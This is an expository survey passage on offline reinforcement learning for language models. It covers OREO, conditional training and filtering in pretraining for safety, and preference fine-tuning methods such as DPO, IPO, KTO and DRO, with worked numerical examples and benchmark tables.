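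### When the only reward comes at the end

For a math problem, the reward usually depends only on the final answer. A solution may contain hundreds of tokens, and a single calculation error can make that answer wrong.

Wang, Hao and colleagues (2024), in *Offline Reinforcement Learning for LLM Multi-Step Reasoning*, train on both correct and incorrect solutions with a method called OREO (offline reasoning optimization). Its value function counts the expected reward minus a KL penalty for moving away from the reference model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$. For the best policy under this penalty, every token satisfies

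$$V(s_t) - V(s_{t+1}) = r_t - \beta \log\frac{\pi(a_t \mid s_t)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a_t \mid s_t)},$$

which is called the *soft Bellman equation*. Before the end of a solution, $r_t = 0$, so the policy should make a token more likely exactly when it raises the value of the solution so far.

Suppose the reference model continues a solution with a useful substitution 27% of the time, which leads to a value of 0.6, and with a mistake 73% of the time, which leads to a value of 0.2. With $\beta = 0.2$, the value before the choice is 0.4. The substitution raises the value by 0.2, so its probability increases by a factor of $e^{0.2/0.2} \approx 2.7$, to 73%. The mistake lowers the value by 0.2, so its probability falls to 27%. Tokens that leave the value unchanged keep their old probabilities.

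The value function has to be learned from the final results. Adding up the equation from step $t$ to the end gives

$$V(s_t) = R_t - \beta \sum_{i \ge t}\log\frac{\pi(a_i \mid s_i)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a_i \mid s_i)}.$$

OREO trains a value network and a policy together to reduce the difference between the two sides of the equation at every token of every logged solution. Each comparison uses the actual outcome directly, so the final reward does not have to pass back through a long chain of one-token estimates. One variant treats a whole reasoning step as a single action.

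The equation holds for each individual solution because the next state is always the old text plus the new token. If a customer's unpredictable reply comes between a clerk's messages, the equation holds only on average, and the same training could credit the clerk's words for a reply that was favorable by chance.

Wang and colleagues tested OREO on school-level and competition-level mathematics and on ALFWorld. It outperformed DPO and KTO, two methods designed for preference data, as well as fine-tuning on correct solutions. A model with 1.5 billion parameters reached 52.5% on the competition problems in MATH, using only the original training problems. Further rounds of OREO training kept improving the policy, while the gains from repeated filtering began to level off. These further rounds were not strictly offline because they used newly generated solutions.

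The value network is also useful after training. For mathematics, the program keeps $B$ partial solutions, generates $B$ possible next steps for each and keeps the $B$ results with the highest estimated values out of $B^2$. Compared with always taking the most likely token, this search improved accuracy on MATH by up to 17.9% in relative terms, comparable to going from 40% to 47%, but it requires much more computation per answer. The survey *LLM Post-Training* (2025) notes that OREO's other computational demands include training the value model and grow with the length of the solutions.

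### Value-based methods in 2025 and 2026

Learning token-level values remains a minority approach. *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of reinforcement learning for language models, finds that value-based methods and credit assignment by backups "remain largely unexplored", while most research uses policy gradients without a learned value function.

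*Reinforcement Learning Meets Large Language Models* (2025) attributes this largely to the enormous number of possible outputs. That is an obstacle for whole replies, but not for single tokens. Long chains of tokens, the resources that extra networks require and uneven results on dialogue seem at least as important.

Some researchers have used values to guide a search rather than to adjust each token. *QLASS* (2025) trains a Q-network by supervised learning and uses it to choose an agent's next step. The network starts from a language model already trained on the agent's tasks. Ordinary Q-learning would have to find rewards by trying random actions, and random text almost never earns any.

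Others have looked for better data. *Bilevel Optimization of Synthetic Trajectories for Multi-Turn LLM Fine-Tuning* (Verma, Tec and colleagues, 2026) supplements real conversations with ones written by language models. Its method, BOOST, still uses the losses of ILQL or Monte Carlo returns, but it learns a weight for each conversation. It raises the weights of conversations that improve the trained model's performance on real conversations held back for validation.

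Concentrating the weight on fewer conversations makes the log effectively smaller. If the normalized weights are $w_i$, the effective number of conversations is $1/\sum_i w_i^2$. For a log of a thousand conversations, this number is a thousand if all have equal weight, but only a hundred if a hundred of them share all the weight equally. BOOST outperformed training with equal weights. It often gave more weight to synthetic conversations that resembled the real ones than to poor conversations in the original log, which its developers had not expected.

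Another line of work keeps a value for the whole prompt and gives up the values of individual tokens. A\*-PO, as *Understanding Reinforcement Learning for Model Training, and future directions with GRAPE* (2025) describes it, estimates this value in advance and then trains on one new answer per prompt. Cheng, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-Behavior Policy Optimization*, use a similar idea that also works on a fixed dataset. They sample 24 answers per prompt from the reference model and compute

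$$\hat{Z} = \frac{1}{24}\sum_{j=1}^{24} e^{r_j/\beta}.$$

In OREO's terms, $\beta \log \hat{Z}$ estimates the value of the prompt, so the samples replace the value network. Each logged answer $y$ with reward $r$ then gets a fixed target for its log-probability:

$$\log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y) + \frac{r}{\beta} - \log \hat{Z}$$

Training makes an answer more likely if its reward is higher than the prompt's value, and less likely if its reward is lower. Wrong answers from any source are therefore usable training data.

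Cheng and colleagues tested the offline version on two Qwen3 models, using correct and incorrect solutions from a larger model along with the sampled answers. The table shows the average share of correct answers on four mathematics benchmarks.

| Model | Supervised fine-tuning | DPO | Offline regression on answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.7 billion parameters | 36.8% | 37.0% | 38.3% |
| 8 billion parameters | 61.5% | 61.9% | 62.7% |

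The gains are consistent but small, between 0.9 and 1.5 percentage points. The method needs no value head, but every token in an answer shares the same target, so the training signal does not identify which step made the answer wrong.

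## Can scores be built into pretraining?

Developers can build scores into pretraining, and the simplest method has worked best. They label text as good or bad, train on all of it, and request good text when the model is in use. In models with up to 8.3 billion parameters, labeling reduced toxic output more than filtering did. But most of the evidence covers fairly small models and qualities that a program can score.

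*Pretraining* is the first and longest stage of training a language model, in which the model learns to predict the next token in a huge collection of text. In offline reinforcement learning terms, this is behavior cloning, and the behavior policy is the combined behavior of everyone who wrote the text. The model therefore learns to produce insults, private phone numbers and sloppy code along with everything else. Developers usually try to suppress such output later, in fine-tuning.

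Korbak, Shi and colleagues (2023), in *Pretraining Language Models with Human Preferences*, used scores throughout pretraining. They trained models on undesirable text annotated with scores, but did not want the models to imitate it, and they describe this setting as closely related to offline reinforcement learning.

### Five ways to use a score

The researchers split each document into segments, which were sentences of prose or lines of code. A program gave each segment a score $R$. They compared ordinary pretraining with five alternatives:

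- *Filtering* is filtered cloning of whole documents, based on their average scores. The model goes through the remaining documents several times, so that the total amount of training stays the same.
- *Conditional training* puts a "good" token before each segment that reaches a cut-off and a "bad" token before the others. The model trains on everything, and users start its output with the "good" token.
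- *Unlikelihood training* imitates the good segments. For each token in a bad segment, it maximizes $\log(1-p)$, where $p$ is the probability that the model gives the token, so that the token becomes less likely.
- *Reward-weighted regression* (RWR) weights each segment by $\exp(R/\beta)$.
- *Advantage-weighted regression* (AWR) first subtracts a value estimate for each token, which comes from a value head on the same network.

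Conditional training works like the Decision Transformer, but it conditions the model on one of two labels, written as *control tokens*, instead of a numerical return. Korbak and colleagues omitted the control token from a random 1% of sentences, which slightly improved the model's general abilities.

They applied each objective to three tasks. For toxicity, the score was minus a classifier's estimate of the probability that a sentence was toxic. For personal information, it was minus the number of names, addresses, phone numbers and similar items per character. For Python code, it was minus the number of violations per character of PEP8, the language's style guide. They trained models with 124 million parameters, the size of the smallest GPT-2, from scratch on 3.32 billion tokens of either web text and books or Python code.

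### Labels did best overall

The researchers sampled 4,096 texts from each model without a prompt and scored them with the same programs that had scored the training data. The average toxicity was 0.0141 after ordinary pretraining and 0.0011 after conditional training, about 13 times lower. The same classifier supplied the labels and judged the output, so some of this drop may reflect toxicity that the classifier can't detect. The scores kept falling throughout training for both conditional training and filtering, so more data might have lowered them further.

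Korbak and colleagues measured a model's general ability mainly by its KL divergence from GPT-3, a much larger model, or, for Python, from GPT-3's relative Codex. Only conditional training was among the best compromises between low divergence and little undesirable content on all three tasks. Filtering removed undesirable content about as well as conditional training, and did better on Python style, but on personal information and Python style it moved the model further from GPT-3 or Codex than any other method did. Unlikelihood training worked well on toxicity but helped little on the other two tasks. RWR and AWR reduced undesirable content only slightly and considerably weakened the models.

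The KL measure favors ordinary pretraining because GPT-3 was trained that way. The objectives ranked differently on a test of programming problems. With ten attempts per problem, all five solved fewer problems than ordinary pretraining. With a hundred attempts, filtering matched ordinary pretraining, but conditional training still solved fewer problems. How much filtering hurts performance therefore depends on which ability matters.

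The researchers also had another language model, InstructGPT, search for prompts that would draw out bad output. In each of ten rounds, it received four earlier prompts, chosen mostly from the more successful ones, and wrote 20 new ones. After ten rounds, conditional training still scored up to ten times better than ordinary pretraining on toxicity and personal information. Unlikelihood training was the most robust method on toxicity and the least robust on personal information.

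Results had not levelled off for any method, so a longer search would probably have found more damaging prompts. A model that did well on average could also do badly on particular prompts. The worst prompt listed for the conditionally trained privacy model, a series of email addresses, drew out 0.058 items of personal information per character, compared with 0.036 for the worst prompt listed for the ordinary model.

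### Labels only at the end

Developers could save much of the labeling work by introducing labels late. Korbak and colleagues tested this by stopping ordinary pretraining after 50% or 90% of the data and using scores only for the rest. The late stages covered about 1.66 billion and 330 million tokens. (The paper's text gives the shorter run as 3.3 billion tokens in one place, but that would be the entire budget, and the set-up and figures agree on about 330 million.)

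Conditional training from the start beat both late runs on every task. For personal information, the scores were 0.0013 with labels throughout, 0.0018 with labels in the second half, and 0.0023 with labels in the last tenth. The paper describes early labels as two to three times as effective as the shorter run, but these figures give a ratio of about 1.8. Models with early labels were also harder to attack. On personal information, their score took ten rounds of searching to reach the level that a late-labeled model reached after one.

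The comparison does not separate the effect of labeling earlier from the effect of labeling more, because the late runs also trained on fewer labeled tokens. Adding two new tokens to a trained model's vocabulary also made the model worse for about 100 million tokens of training, nearly a third of the shorter run. But even the shorter run used a much larger share of the training budget than fine-tuning usually does. The researchers also tried fine-tuning with online reinforcement learning and a KL penalty, but left it out because its results were not competitive with supervised fine-tuning.

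### Why did RWR and AWR lose?

Korbak and colleagues do not explain why two established offline algorithms performed worse than training with a pair of labels. Their published settings suggest some reasons, but these are conjecture.

One possible reason is that the weights were too similar. In the toxicity task, RWR used $\beta = 1$, and $R$ ranged from −1 to 0. A sentence that was certainly toxic got a weight of $e^{-1} \approx 0.37$, compared with 1 for a harmless sentence. Even with perfect training, these weights could not reduce the expected toxicity of the next sentence in a given context by more than a factor of 2.7. In the personal information task, RWR used $\beta = 10$, and a 100-character sentence with two names had a score of −0.02. Its weight was $e^{-0.002} \approx 0.998$, so training was almost the same as ordinary pretraining. A smaller $\beta$ would have separated good and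 bad text more sharply, but the researchers chose $\beta$ by comparing results, so stronger weights may have caused other problems.

The loss of general ability may have come from the batch size, the number of examples a network processes before each update. In the toxicity task, RWR and AWR used batches 16 times as large as the other methods, so they made one sixteenth as many updates on the same amount of text. The table shows average scores on GLUE, a set of language-understanding tests, after fine-tuning on each test.

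| Objective | Toxicity: batch size | Toxicity: GLUE | Personal information: batch size | Personal information: GLUE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary pretraining | 64 | 72.1 | 64 | 72.1 |
| Conditional training | 64 | 71.4 | 64 | 72.5 |
| Filtering | 64 | 71.0 | 64 | 71.4 |
| Unlikelihood | 64 | 68.8 | 64 | 72.9 |
| AWR | 1,024 | 66.0 | 64 | 72.7 |
| RWR | 1,024 | 58.2 | 64 | 70.1 |

A network without pretraining scored 53.4. When AWR used the same batch size as the other methods, it did as well as ordinary pretraining, so weighting does not necessarily damage a language model. But the two tasks also differed in their rewards and in $\beta$, so the table doesn't prove that the batch size was responsible.

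The problem also suited conditional training. Return-conditioned policies have trouble with lucky outcomes and stitching, but here each segment had its own score, which depended on the text and not on chance. With enough data, a model given the "good" token generates good segments in the same proportions as they follow the earlier text in the training data. Removing the bad segments from the training targets would lead to the same policy, but with conditional training the model can also learn grammar and facts from them. Korbak and colleagues did not test methods with Bellman backups, so their result does not show that labels beat offline reinforcement learning in general. A quality that only becomes apparent at the end of a long conversation would be a harder test for labels.

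### Control tokens in other models

Control tokens were already in use in fine-tuning. In Quark, which Ximing Lu and others published in 2022, a model writes new text and a reward function sorts it into bands from worst to best. The model learns to write each band's text after that band's token, then uses the best band's token to write the next round of text. Quark keeps collecting text from the current policy, so it is not an offline method. In 2023, Yi Dong and others at NVIDIA introduced SteerLM, which labels recorded replies with numbers for several qualities, such as helpfulness, humor and toxicity. The user can then set each number separately instead of requesting a single overall score.

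Google used the idea in pretraining PaLM 2, a large language model released in 2023, by adding control tokens for toxicity to a small part of the data. This shows that the method was practical for a major developer, but not whether it works better than filtering. Answering that question requires comparing models that are otherwise alike.

### Labels and filtering at larger scale

In *Adding Instructions during Pretraining* (2023), Prabhumoye, Patwary and colleagues at NVIDIA compared labeling training text by toxicity with filtering out toxic text, using models of 357 million to 8.3 billion parameters. They divided the text into samples of 2,000 tokens and scored each one with Perspective API, a commercial toxicity classifier. They then added a sentence such as "This is a non-toxic post" to the start of most of the clearly toxic and clearly harmless samples, leaving about 65% of all samples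 unchanged. For the filtered models, they replaced the 4% of samples that scored at least 0.5 with harmless text.

The researchers generated 25 continuations of each test prompt and measured the probability that at least one was toxic. Averaged over the four smaller configurations, filtering reduced this probability by 17% and labels by 61%. At 8.3 billion parameters, the reductions were 19.6% and 69.5%, so the advantage of labels did not shrink with model size. Most of the benefit of labels appeared only when the prompt began with the non-toxic label. As in the smaller study, the same classifier labeled the data and evaluated the results.

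Filtering did less harm here than Korbak and colleagues had found. It barely affected standard benchmark scores, and models trained on filtered data were slightly better at detecting offensive text than those trained on unfiltered data. This is probably because Prabhumoye and colleagues replaced the discarded samples with new text. When they removed whole toxic documents without replacing them, the model's ability to detect offensive text fell by 8%.

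They also found that coarse labels worked better than exact ones. Training on text labeled with one of two toxicity values, 0.1 or 0.5, reduced the probability of toxic output by 36%, while using the classifier's scores to two decimal places reduced it by only 7%. This may be because each exact score occurs less often, so the model has fewer examples from which to learn what it means.

Maini, Goyal and colleagues (2025) later tested labels on far more data in *Safety Pretraining*, training models with 1.7 billion parameters on 600 billion tokens. They inserted a harm tag at random positions in harmful text, at a rate of 5% of the sequence length, and never in safe text. When the model is in use, a search program extends several candidate texts at once, checks how likely the harm tag is to come next in each, and discards the half where the tag is most likely.

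The table shows how often the finished models complied with harmful requests. All of them had been fine-tuned for safety and then fine-tuned again on ordinary math problems, which often weakens earlier safety training.

| Pretraining data | Compliance with harmful requests |
|---|---|
| Unmodified web text | 38.8% |
| Only the safest text | 43.8% |
| Harmful text rewritten with context added | 33.6% |
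| Also examples of refusals | 25.1% |
| Also moral education | 20.0% |
| Also harm tags, with the tag-based search | 8.4% |

Filtering alone made matters worse, apparently because a model that has never seen harmful text doesn't learn how to respond to it. This is consistent with the earlier results, in which filtering reduced toxic output, because a model that rarely writes insults on its own can still comply when someone asks for help with a crime.

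Maini and colleagues also trained a model with tags added only in fine-tuning, after ordinary pretraining. It complied with about 30% of the requests, compared with about 8% for the model with tags in pretraining. This supports labeling early, but the 8% model was apparently also trained on the rewritten text, refusals and moral education. The drop from 20.0% to 8.4% is a fairer measure of the effect of the tags and the search.

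### Does it have to be from the very start?

Korbak and colleagues concluded that developers should use human preferences from the beginning of pretraining. Sam, Goyal and colleagues tested this in *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?* (2026), using the same kinds of data and the same model size. They introduced the rewritten text, refusals and tags from the start, after 20% of pretraining or after 60%. They also trained another model only on safe text.

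With the tag-based search, starting at once generally gave the safest results, probably because the model had longer to learn what the tag means. The exception was an attack that adds an optimized string of characters to a request, against which starting after 20% or 60% of training worked better. With ordinary sampling, which ignores the tag, starting later was also often safer. However, the late-starting models had trained only on safe text until then, while the late runs in the 2023 study began with unlabeled text of every kind. The newer result therefore does not show that a model can safely imitate harmful text first and learn the labels later.

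Labels also have a weakness that better timing can't remove. When Korbak and colleagues tested their models against hostile prompts, the "good" token came first and the prompt followed, so the prompt could outweigh it. Castillo, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Steerable by Design*, describe the problem as follows. If $f$ is a hidden property of the text, such as its tone, a model predicts the next token $x_t$ from the earlier text $c$ by averaging over the possible properties:

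$$p(x_t \mid c) = \sum_f p(x_t \mid c, f)\, p(f \mid c)$$

Suppose the next word is an insult 20% of the time in hostile text and 0.1% of the time in civil text. If the model gives hostile text a 1% probability, it gives an insult a probability of about 0.3%. A prompt that raises the probability of hostile text to 60% raises the probability of an insult to about 12%. If the model reliably treated $f$ as civil, the probability of an insult would stay at 0.1% whatever the prompt contained.

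To get closer to this, Castillo and colleagues send the labels through a separate network, which the language model can read but the text can't change. Their model with 3 billion parameters has 844 labels for features of the upcoming text, instead of only "good" and "bad". They also splice the training documents so that earlier text predicts later text less well, which makes the model rely more on the labels. The model resisted prompts designed to undo the steering much better than Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, an ordinary model of similar size. A version with 400 million parameters also beat a closely matched model without the separate network. These results suggest that labels can be more robust, but the method requires a different architecture and labeled data.

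Developers still filter pretraining data. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes removing sexual content and sensitive personal information from a recent model's pretraining data, then training the model further for safety. Filtering has a clear advantage for private data, since a model can't reveal a phone number that was never in its training data. A model trained on labeled data still learns from the bad text, and anyone who can enter the "bad" token can use it to generate more.

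## Is preference fine-tuning a form of offline reinforcement learning?

Fine-tuning a language model on a fixed set of human preferences is a simple form of offline reinforcement learning. The goal is a high expected reward without collecting new data, but most methods treat each answer as a single decision and don't learn values for the steps within it. The best-known method can also shift probability to answers that nobody rated, which is an example of the problem offline reinforcement learning has with actions missing from its data.

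In the standard procedure, *reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF), developers first fine-tune a pretrained model on good answers. The model then writes pairs of answers, people choose the better one in each pair, and a reward model learns to predict their choices. Finally, an algorithm such as PPO trains the fine-tuned model, now called the policy, to produce answers with higher predicted reward, with a KL penalty for moving away from where it started. The comparisons stay fixed during this last stage, but the policy trains on answers it has just written.

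### Removing the reward model

*Direct preference optimization* (DPO) replaces the last two stages with one supervised loss. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, start from the same objective as RLHF. The prompt $x$ is the state, the whole answer $y$ is the action, and $\beta$ sets the weight of the KL penalty. The best policy has the same form as in advantage-weighted regression, with the reference model in place of the behavior policy:

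$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\,\frac{e^{r(x,y)/\beta}}{Z(x)}$$

$Z(x)$ is a sum over every possible answer, which is far too long to compute. But taking logarithms and solving for the reward gives

$$r(x,y) = \beta \log\frac{\pi^*(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x),$$

where the unknown term depends only on the prompt.

The other ingredient is the *Bradley–Terry model* of choice. It gives the probability that a person prefers answer $y_w$ to answer $y_l$ as

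$$P(y_w \succ y_l \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

Under the Bradley-Terry model, if one answer's reward is 1 higher than the other's, people choose it about 73% of the time. In *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback*, Zeng, Viano and colleagues (2026) derive the model by assuming that a person perceives each reward with a random error drawn from a Gumbel distribution and picks the answer that seems better.

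The model uses only the difference between two rewards for the same prompt, so $\beta \log Z(x)$ cancels. Let $\pi_\theta$ be the network in training, which takes the place of $\pi^*$, and let $u_w$ and $u_l$ be the log-ratios $\log(\pi_\theta/\pi_{\text{ref}})$ of the chosen and the rejected answer. Averaged over the recorded pairs, the DPO loss is then

$$L_{\text{DPO}} = -\mathbb{E}_{\mathcal{D}}\big[\log\sigma\big(\beta\,(u_w - u_l)\big)\big].$$

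The preference loss doesn't need a separate reward model because the policy's own log-ratios take its place. It also doesn't need samples from the policy, because it averages over recorded pairs, whereas the original objective averages over the policy's answers.

Suppose $\beta = 0.1$, and the log-ratio is $+2$ for the chosen answer and $-1$ for the rejected one. The policy is then about 7.4 times as likely as the reference model to produce the chosen answer, and about 0.37 times as likely to produce the rejected one. The margin is $0.1 \times (2 - (-1)) = 0.3$, so the policy implies a preference probability of $\sigma(0.3) \approx 0.574$, and the loss is $-\log 0.574 \approx 0.554$. Before training, both log-ratios are zero, so the probability is 0.5 and the loss is 0.693.

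Each update raises the probability of the chosen answer relative to the rejected one, and is larger when the policy currently ranks the pair wrongly. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues found that the model could degenerate without this weighting.

"Direct Preference Optimization: Your Language Model is Secretly a Reward Model" tested DPO on models with up to 6 billion parameters. On summaries of Reddit posts, GPT-4 preferred DPO's output to human-written summaries about 61% of the time, compared with 57% for PPO, and human raters preferred DPO to PPO 58% of the time. The evidence on dialogue was weaker. The paper found no settings at which a publicly available PPO model outperformed an ordinary pretrained model with 2.8 billion parameters, so it used the best of 128 sampled answers as a rough substitute for PPO.

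*Identity preference optimization* (IPO), which Mohammad Gheshlaghi Azar and others published in 2023, changes the function applied to the margin $z$. DPO's loss is $\log(1+e^{-z})$, which keeps falling as the margin grows. If the data contain only one judgment per pair, the loss is lowest at an infinite margin, however large $\beta$ is. *Offline Regularised Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models Alignment* (Richemond, Tang and colleagues, 2024) gives IPO's loss as $(z-1)^2$, which is lowest at a margin of 1. With $\beta = 0.1$, training stops widening the gap when the two log-ratios differ by 10.

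### The case for and against the name

Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues call DPO "RL-free" because it needs no reinforcement learning algorithm. But its training data are fixed, and other models may have written the answers, in which case those models are the behavior policy. Its objective is expected reward minus a KL penalty, which is also the objective behind weighted imitation in robotics. To reduce distribution shift when the model that wrote the answers isn't available, DPO's developers recommend first fine-tuning the reference model on the chosen answers, so that it resembles the missing model.

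One objection is that preference fine-tuning treats a whole answer as one action. With no later decisions to evaluate, the problem is a *contextual bandit*, the one-step version of reinforcement learning. However, Liu, Shi and Sun (2026) note in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that many RLHF methods make the same simplification. Standard RLHF also gives its learned reward only at the end of an answer, although PPO then estimates values for individual tokens.

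Another objection is that the data contain comparisons instead of rewards. This limits what DPO can learn, because adding the same amount to both replies' rewards leaves the comparison unchanged. If both replies are terrible, the data show only which was less bad. Still, a comparison is evidence about rewards, and robotics researchers have also trained policies offline on preferences between recorded segments of behavior.

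A more important difference is that DPO doesn't explicitly learn values. It has no backups, so it doesn't carry a good result from one recorded answer back to an earlier step in another. *From $r$ to $Q^*$* (Rafailov, Hejna and colleagues, 2024) argues that DPO nevertheless learns values implicitly. For the best policy, the soft Bellman equation that OREO uses holds at every token. Summing it over an answer shows that the total reward equals the prompt's value, $V(s_0)$, plus $\beta$ times the sum of the tokens' log-ratios. Both answers in a pair begin at the same prompt, so $V(s_0)$ cancels just as $Z(x)$ did, and the result is again the DPO loss. In this derivation, $\beta$ times each token's log-ratio is its advantage under the KL penalty, and the network's raw scores for the next token, from which it computes the probabilities, are Q-values.

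One experiment tested whether these advantages are meaningful, using a model with 2.8 billion parameters trained on preferences between whole summaries. Two errors were inserted into a correct summary of a post about a job offer, a salary of 250k instead of 38k and a management position instead of an entry-level one. The log-ratios fell at the wrong words and changed little elsewhere, even though the training data had no labels for individual words. In another test, a search that kept the five most likely partial summaries raised the win rate, as judged by GPT-4, by 10 to 15%. Wider searches produced very long summaries and lower win rates.

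The word-level result is encouraging, but it rests on a few examples the researchers inspected by eye. The mathematical result is also less specific to DPO than it may seem, because the researchers show that *any* language model's scores are the optimal Q-values for some reward. Whether that reward resembles what people want depends on the data. The derivation, like OREO's training, breaks down if a customer's unpredictable replies come between the model's messages.

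DPO is therefore best described as one-step offline reinforcement learning. Ethayarajh, Xu and colleagues (2024) support this description with an experiment in *KTO*, their paper on Kahneman–Tversky optimization. They trained models from two families, with 1.4 to 30 billion parameters, using an offline version of PPO that gave every chosen answer a reward of $+1$ and every rejected one $-1$. This version matched DPO on every model except the largest, although it was sensitive to its settings.

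The same experiment included conditional training, which had done best in pretraining. DPO and offline PPO matched or beat it at every model size, and the gap was statistically significant at 13 billion parameters and above. So the success of control tokens in pretraining did not carry over to this kind of fine-tuning.

### One score per answer

Users rarely compare two answers to the same question, but many click a thumbs-up or thumbs-down button. Some methods train directly on these scores for single, unpaired answers. DPO removes $Z(x)$ by subtracting the rejected answer's reward from the preferred answer's, but these methods need another baseline.

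*Direct reward optimization* (DRO), the method of Richemond and colleagues, learns the baseline as a value function. Rearranging the formula for the best policy gives $r - V(x) = \tau \log(\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}})$, where $V(x) = \tau\log Z(x)$ and $\tau$ plays the role of $\beta$. DRO trains a policy and a value network together to reduce the squared difference between the two sides:

$$L_{\text{DRO}} = \frac{1}{2}\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,y,r)\sim\mathcal{D}}\left[\left(r - V(x) - \tau\log\frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}\right)^2\right]$$

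Subtracting a value only reduces noise in online policy-gradient training, but DRO needs it to avoid biased updates, because its answers come from another policy.

DRO applies the same condition as OREO, but once per answer instead of at every token. *Enhancing Multi-Step Reasoning Abilities of Language Models through Direct Q-Function Optimization* (2024) introduces a multi-step alternative, *direct Q-function optimization*. The paper argues that DRO loses the information about where an error occurred because it adds up any scores for individual reasoning steps.

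KTO needs only a label for each answer, good or bad. It takes its name from Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky, whose prospect theory describes how people judge gains and losses relative to a reference point. Let $u$ be an answer's log-ratio, as before, and $z_0$ the reference point. With the default weights, the loss is

$$1 - \sigma\big(\beta(u - z_0)\big) \text{ for a good answer}, \qquad 1 - \sigma\big(\beta(z_0 - u)\big) \text{ for a bad one.}$$

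In principle, $z_0$ is the KL divergence between the policy and the reference model. Estimating it properly would require fresh samples, so KTO pairs prompts with answers to other prompts in the same batch, averages their log-ratios, and sets the average to zero if it is negative.

Unlike DPO's loss, both expressions level off in both directions. Suppose someone accidentally marked a terrible answer as good, and its log-ratio is 100 below the reference point. With $\beta = 0.1$, KTO's update is about 5,500 times weaker than for an answer at the reference point. DPO would give nearly its full weight to a pair with the same gap. But KTO may also ignore correct labels that are hard to learn.

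*Leftover Lunch* (2023) introduced Advantage-Leftover Lunch (A-LoL), which also treats an answer as a single action. A-LoL first fine-tunes a reference model on all the answers and estimates each prompt's expected score under that model. It then trains the new policy to imitate only the answers that scored above this expectation. Each answer is weighted by its advantage, which is its margin above the expected score, and by the ratio of its probability under the new policy to its probability under the reference model. This resembles filtered cloning with a separate cut-off for each prompt, so an answer with a modest score can be kept if the prompt is difficult. The scores can come from an existing classifier or a hand-written rule.

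| Method | Data needed | Baseline |
|---|---|---|
| DPO | Two answers to each prompt and a choice between them | The rejected answer |
| KTO | One answer per prompt, marked good or bad | One estimate for the whole batch |
| DRO | One answer per prompt with a numerical score | A learned value for each prompt |
| A-LoL | One answer per prompt with a numerical score | The expected score under the reference model |

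Ethayarajh and colleagues compared KTO with DPO by splitting each preference pair into one good and one bad answer. The table shows results for a 7-billion-parameter model trained on UltraFeedback, a collection of scored answers. MMLU tests general knowledge, GSM8K tests school mathematics, HumanEval tests programming, and BBH tests a range of difficult reasoning tasks.

| Test | Supervised fine-tuning only | DPO | KTO | KTO, one answer per prompt |
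|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 57.2 | 58.2 | 58.6 | 58.0 |
| GSM8K | 39.0 | 40.0 | 53.5 | 50.0 |
| HumanEval | 30.1 | 30.1 | 30.9 | 30.7 |
| BBH | 46.3 | 44.1 | 52.6 | 49.9 |

KTO's advantage is large only on GSM8K and BBH. When the researchers replaced its loss with a logarithm like DPO's, the scores on these tests fell to 42.5 and 43.2, close to DPO's. This suggests that KTO gained more from the shape of its loss than from the format of its data. In another experiment, KTO still outperformed DPO after the researchers discarded 90% of the good answers and gave the remaining ones more weight. *MR-Align* (2025), which uses KTO to make reasoning models more factual, cites this tolerance for unbalanced labels.

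DRO in turn did better than KTO on UltraFeedback. With the language model PaLM 2 as the judge, DRO's answers won 63.4% of direct comparisons for models with 770 million parameters and 57.5% for models with 3 billion. But DRO had more information, because it used UltraFeedback's numerical scores, which Richemond and colleagues reduced to good or bad for KTO, depending on whether a score was above the batch average. A separate test supports DRO's use of a value for each prompt. The usual version won 76.6% of comparisons with the starting model, while a version with one value for the whole batch won 72.1%.

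Both sets of results come from the developers of the winning method. Ethayarajh and colleagues, who developed KTO, recommend it for good-or-bad labels and for noisy or contradictory preferences, but expect DPO to do better on clean comparisons.

### Answers that nobody rated

DPO's loss depends only on the difference between two log-ratios, so both answers in a pair can become less likely without the loss increasing. The probability they lose goes to answers outside the pair.

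| Answer | Reference model | Policy A | Policy B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chosen | 0.300 | 0.572 | 0.150 |
| Rejected | 0.300 | 0.028 | 0.007 |
| Never rated | 0.400 | 0.400 | 0.843 |

For both policies, the two log-ratios differ by 3, so with $\beta = 0.1$ the loss is about 0.554, the same as for the earlier pair. But Policy B halves the probability of the chosen answer and usually gives an answer that no one has judged. Similarly, the Q-learner offered vouchers because there was no record of what a voucher was worth.

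The KL divergence from the reference model is about 0.30 for Policy A and 0.50 for Policy B, so an explicit penalty would favor A. *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) describes DPO's KL constraint as implicit in its use of the reference model. This description is correct for the exact solution of the original problem. With a finite set of pairs, however, the loss does not measure how much probability has moved to answers outside those pairs, and the outcome depends on how the network generalizes.

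Rafailov, Hejna and colleagues observed such a decline when they trained on Reddit summaries. The chosen and rejected summaries both became less likely, while the gap between them grew. They explain the decline with an identity:

$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_{\text{ref}}}\left[\log\frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}\right] = -D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi_{\text{ref}} \,\|\, \pi)$$

The right-hand side is negative whenever the policy differs from the reference model, so log-ratios must fall on average over the reference model's own answers. If developers have fine-tuned that model on the chosen answers, those answers resemble its own, and their log-ratios should fall too. This fine-tuning, which is recommended to reduce distribution shift, therefore makes the decline more likely. When the researchers skipped it, the chosen summaries stayed more likely under the policy than under the reference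 model. But Ethayarajh and colleagues found that models trained with DPO without prior fine-tuning tend to ramble and invent entire conversations.

A policy that improves on its data has to move probability from the recorded answers to new ones, so a decline in the recorded answers' probability is not always a failure. But the loss does not measure whether a new answer is better or worse, so the probability may move to worse ones.

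Several changes to the loss limit the damage. IPO's finite target removes the incentive to widen the gap forever, although Policies A and B would still have equal losses. Soft labels also remove this incentive. If the target probability is 0.8 instead of 1, DPO's loss is lowest at a margin of about 1.39.

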